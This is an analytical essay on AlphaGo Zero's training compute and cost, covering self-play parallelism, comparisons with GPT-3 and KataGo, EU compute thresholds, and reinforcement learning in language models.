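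Self-play is easy to spread over many machines because no game depends on another game in progress. Each machine receives the latest network and sends back finished games. AlphaGo Zero's large network had about 46 million weights, and a new version could replace it at most once every 1,000 updates, or about every 19 minutes. But the GPUs computing the gradient updates had to combine their results for every update, about once every 1.1 seconds. At two bytes per move probability, the finished games from all the self-play machines together took up only about 1.3 megabytes per second.

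Adding machines helps only up to a point. The moves within a game have to be played in order, so a game of 211 moves takes one and a half to three minutes however many machines there are. With many more machines, DeepMind would have collected more games from each version of the network, but the network would not have improved in proportion. Still, self-play could use far more chips than ordinary training could at the time.

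### Why language models used less

Most language systems of the time were recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and need the result for each word before processing the next. Several chips could work on different sentences, but they had to combine their gradients before each update. OpenAI calls this data parallelism and says that diminishing returns limited the value of larger runs between 2014 and 2016, when big projects used 10 to 100 GPUs. Splitting a fixed batch among more chips gives each chip less work between exchanges, while using a larger batch eventually stops making each update much better.

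OpenAI attributes the growth of 2016 and 2017 partly to methods that avoid this problem, such as expert iteration and architecture search. Expert iteration is the general name for AlphaGo Zero's way of learning from its own search. In architecture search, a program tries out many network designs, which can run side by side like games of Go. Google's Neural Architecture Search trained 12,800 candidate networks, using 800 GPUs for 28 days, while the translation system in OpenAI's list used 96 GPUs for nine days. So games were not the only work that could use hundreds of chips at once.

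The type of chip probably mattered as well. If DeepMind used first-generation TPUs for self-play, as seems very likely, then most of AlphaGo Zero's compute came from chips that could run a network but not train one, so Google could not have used them to train a language model instead. Self-play could use the large fleets of chips that companies already had for running models.

Language datasets were also small. Google's Seq2Seq, a translation system from 2014, trained on 652 million words and went through them 7.5 times. One pass took about 1.5e18 FLOP by OpenAI's formula. Using AlphaGo Zero's 3e23 FLOP to train the same model on the same text would have taken about 200,000 passes, and nearly all of them would have been useless.

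A much larger model with much more text could have used that compute productively, as GPT-3 later did with about 300 billion tokens. Google's production translation system already had far more data than its research version, so text was not the main obstacle. Developers lacked a suitable network and a reason to expect that the expense would pay off. The Transformer, which processes all the words of a training text at once, appeared only four months before AlphaGo Zero. In December 2017, researchers at Baidu published early measurements of how error falls with more data, and OpenAI published its scaling laws for language models in January 2020. DeepMind had better evidence that its spending would pay off, because earlier versions of AlphaGo had already beaten the best human players.

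### What the run cost

Dan Huang's *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* is the source of the usual cost estimate, $35 million. Huang multiplied the estimated TPU-hours of the 40-day run by Google's March 2018 cloud price of $6.50 per TPU per hour. The same method gives $3 million for the three-day run.

This estimate is probably too high even as a rental price. The $6.50 bought an hour on a Cloud TPU, a board with four second-generation chips and a combined peak of 1.8e14 FLOP per second. Huang applied that price to each TPU and assumed four TPUs in each self-play machine. Charging $6.50 an hour per machine instead lowers the estimate to about $9 million. At 33% utilisation, 3e23 FLOP would have taken 1.4 million board-hours on Cloud TPUs, which would also have cost about $9 million.

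Sevilla and colleagues set the $35 million beside estimates for two later systems and warn that all three are rough. Dividing by compute shows how poorly they compare:

| System | Estimated cost | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost per 1e23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | $35 million | about 3e23 | $12 million |
| AlphaStar | $12 million | 6e22 to 1.1e23 | $11 million to $20 million |
| GPT-3 | $4.6 million | 3.1e23 | $1.5 million |

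AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 took about the same compute to train, so the eightfold difference in their estimated costs comes mostly from the prices and hardware that each estimate assumes. The difference is not evidence that DeepMind was willing to pay eight times as much as OpenAI.

DeepMind did not pay the cloud price, which covers the provider's buildings, staff, idle hours and profit as well as the chips. OpenAI's figure of single-digit millions of dollars for the largest runs of the time is the price of buying the hardware, which the buyer keeps afterwards. If the hardware cost $5 million and lasted three years, 40 days of use would account for about $180,000 of that. Electricity for 5,700 chips over 40 days would have added around $20,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, not counting cooling or the rest of each machine. This assumes about 40 watts per chip, which is implied by Huang's comparison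 of the power use of 6,380 TPUs to that of 12,760 human brains.

The cost to Google also depends on what else the chips could have done. If they would otherwise have sat idle, the run was cheap, but if they were needed for search or translation, it cost more than the depreciation. None of these figures includes salaries or failed experiments. My best estimate is a rental value of around $10 million and an internal cost well below that, possibly under $1 million.

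### Were games the compute frontier?

Games were the frontier in the sense that the largest known training runs as of 2018 were for game-playing systems. The first two systems above 1e23 FLOP in the 2024 dataset of Rahman and colleagues both played Go, and the next, the chatbot Meena, came more than two years later.

But both systems came from a single DeepMind project, and the 40-day run was unusually large even for that project. AlphaZero was announced less than two months after AlphaGo Zero, and Wu estimates that its main Go run took about 41 TPU-years. If those were first-generation TPUs at 33% utilisation, that is 4e22 FLOP, roughly an eighth of AlphaGo Zero's total.

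Compute for games did not grow steadily either. Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate trends for each field from 2009 to 2022. Compute doubled every 4.8 months for 36 language systems and every 6.0 months for 25 vision systems, with fairly narrow intervals. For 13 game systems, the best estimate was 4.5 months, but the interval included no growth. They suggest this may be because there were too few systems, because different games are separate fields, or because nobody was advancing games as systematically. They also excluded some game systems, including ones that played poker and the card game Hanabi, for using unusually little compute.

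Rahman and colleagues found no game-playing system above 1e23 FLOP after the two Go programs, but some cases are borderline. Epoch AI's newer estimate for AlphaStar is 1.1e23. Facebook's ELF OpenGo, a 2019 replication of AlphaZero, used 2,000 V100 GPUs for about two weeks, according to Wu. At the V100's peak of 1.25e14 FLOP per second and 33% utilisation, that is also about 1e23. A second company was therefore willing to use this much compute, though to reproduce DeepMind's result rather than go beyond it.

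It is also possible that AlphaGo Zero was only the largest *published* run, as OpenAI suspected. Rahman and colleagues say they don't know how many large models developers have kept secret. Advertising and recommendation systems are plausible candidates for a larger unpublished run, since they had huge datasets and earned money directly. But there is no specific evidence of a larger run in 2017.

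Games held the record for training compute for a while, but they did not lead its growth. Self-play was the first method that could make good use of 1e23 FLOP, and Go suited it unusually well. Its rules are easy to simulate, every game has a clear winner, and both players see the whole board, so the program can search ahead. In StarCraft, where players see only part of the map, DeepMind had to use other training methods.

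### How much compute Go actually needed

KataGo shows how much of the compute was avoidable. Its main run used an average of 26 to 27 V100 GPUs for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years, and produced 4.2 million games. ELF OpenGo had used about 74 GPU-years. KataGo won 239, 246 and 254 games in three matches of 400 games each against ELF's final network. It was therefore somewhat stronger, with about a fiftieth of the compute.

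At 33% utilisation, KataGo's run used about 1.8e21 FLOP, around 1/160 of AlphaGo Zero's total. That ratio may exaggerate the improvement, because DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero and nobody has played the two against each other. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run is a fairer comparison, because its network was the same size as KataGo's final one. KataGo used about a fifteenth as much compute as that run.

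Wu tested the main improvements by leaving out one at a time in two-day runs and measuring how much longer training took to reach the same strength:

| Improvement | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | 1.65x |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60x |
| Go-specific inputs and rules for ending games | 1.55x |
| Varying the number of simulations per move | 1.37x |
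| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30x |
| Forcing some exploration, then removing it from the training data | 1.25x |

Together, these techniques make training about nine times faster. Wu thinks the true speedup is larger, because several of them were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. KataGo also started with a small network and enlarged it in stages, so its early games took little compute.

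Two of the improvements address the shortage of information in game results. KataGo predicts who will own each point on the board, so it can learn which area it misjudged instead of only that it lost. It also searches thoroughly on a quarter of its turns, using up to 1,000 simulations for most of the run, and uses 200 or fewer on the other turns. It learns which moves to choose only from the thorough searches, but the quick ones let it finish more games and learn from their results.

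The Go-specific inputs include information such as which captures a player can force. DeepMind deliberately left such knowledge out of AlphaGo Zero, so some of the extra compute went into showing that a program could do without it. Compute alone also did not produce the best Go program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that later KataGo networks had taken more than 15,000 V100-equivalent GPU-days to train, which is about 5e22 FLOP by the same calculation. That is 29 times as much as the original KataGo run but a sixth of AlphaGo Zero's total.

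Eric Jang's rebuild was cheaper still. He told Dwarkesh Patel that the company Prime Intellect donated about $10,000 of computing, of which roughly $4,000 went into early experiments and $3,000 into the final run. Jang reports on the project's 2026 code page, *AutoGo*, that the best model wins 77% of its games against a recent KataGo release.

However, Jang's program trained against KataGo rather than learning from scratch, so it benefited from the compute that had gone into KataGo. At the time of the interview, Jang was still testing a version without that help. Beating KataGo also doesn't prove that a program is better at Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* showed that a program trained specifically to beat KataGo can do so by exploiting its blind spots while playing badly in general. The $3,000 is therefore the cost of catching up with an available opponent rather than of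 reproducing AlphaGo Zero's achievement in 2026. Jang says that doing something first always takes much more compute than repeating it.

The search that took up most of AlphaGo Zero's compute may not be essential during training. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, which learned Go from scratch in five months on modest hardware, without using search during training.

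### The same compute in a language model

GPT-3 used about as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but with a much larger network and far fewer inputs. AlphaGo Zero evaluated positions about 10 trillion times with a network of 46 million weights, while GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens with a network of 175 billion weights, nearly 4,000 times as many. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write articles, often with only a few examples of the task, whereas AlphaGo Zero could only play Go on a full-size board.

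AlphaGo Zero poses a problem for rules that use training compute to identify general-purpose models. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a threshold of 1e23 FLOP, which AlphaGo Zero exceeds by most estimates. Self-play would arguably count toward that total, because the EU's AI Act includes synthetic data generation in training compute. But the guidelines also require that a model can generate language, or images or video from text. AlphaGo Zero produces only moves and a prediction of the winner, so it does not qualify. The Commission's reason for this requirement is similar to what the comparison with GPT-3 suggests, that compute alone does not show how many kinds of task a model can do.

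### Reinforcement learning in language models

Since 2024, AI developers have again spent large amounts of compute generating training data, this time with language models. A model tries a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. As in self-play, the model produces its own data, and many chips can work on separate attempts.

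Developers rarely disclose how much of their compute goes into reinforcement learning. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek reported in December 2025 that it budgeted more than 10% of the cost of pretraining on text for post-training its V3.2 model, which includes reinforcement learning. xAI described Grok 4's reinforcement learning as "pretraining scale", which would make it about half of the total compute. AlphaGo Zero had no pretraining, so generating games took more than 99% of its compute.

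The two methods also learn differently from each attempt. AlphaGo Zero's search gives the network something to imitate in every position, even in games it loses. A language model typically gets one score for an attempt that may be 100,000 tokens long, with nothing to show which tokens mattered. Jang gives the example of two equal players who play 100 games of 300 moves. If one player wins 51 because of a single better move, a method that imitates the winner copies that move along with thousands that made no difference.

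Self-play also adjusts the difficulty automatically. A program playing itself wins about half the time, and a win-or-loss result provides the most information, one bit, when both outcomes are equally likely. If a language model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, each attempt provides only about 0.01 bits on average, and if it never solves the problem, the attempts provide none. Developers therefore have to find problems that the model can solve sometimes but not always, and whose answers a program can check.

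AlphaGo Zero's search would be hard to apply to language, because it relies on counting how often it has tried each move. Jang points out that a language model has so many possible next thoughts that it would almost never try the same one twice, which makes those counts useless. Some form of looking ahead may still work for language models, but Jang doubts it will use AlphaGo's rule for choosing what to explore.
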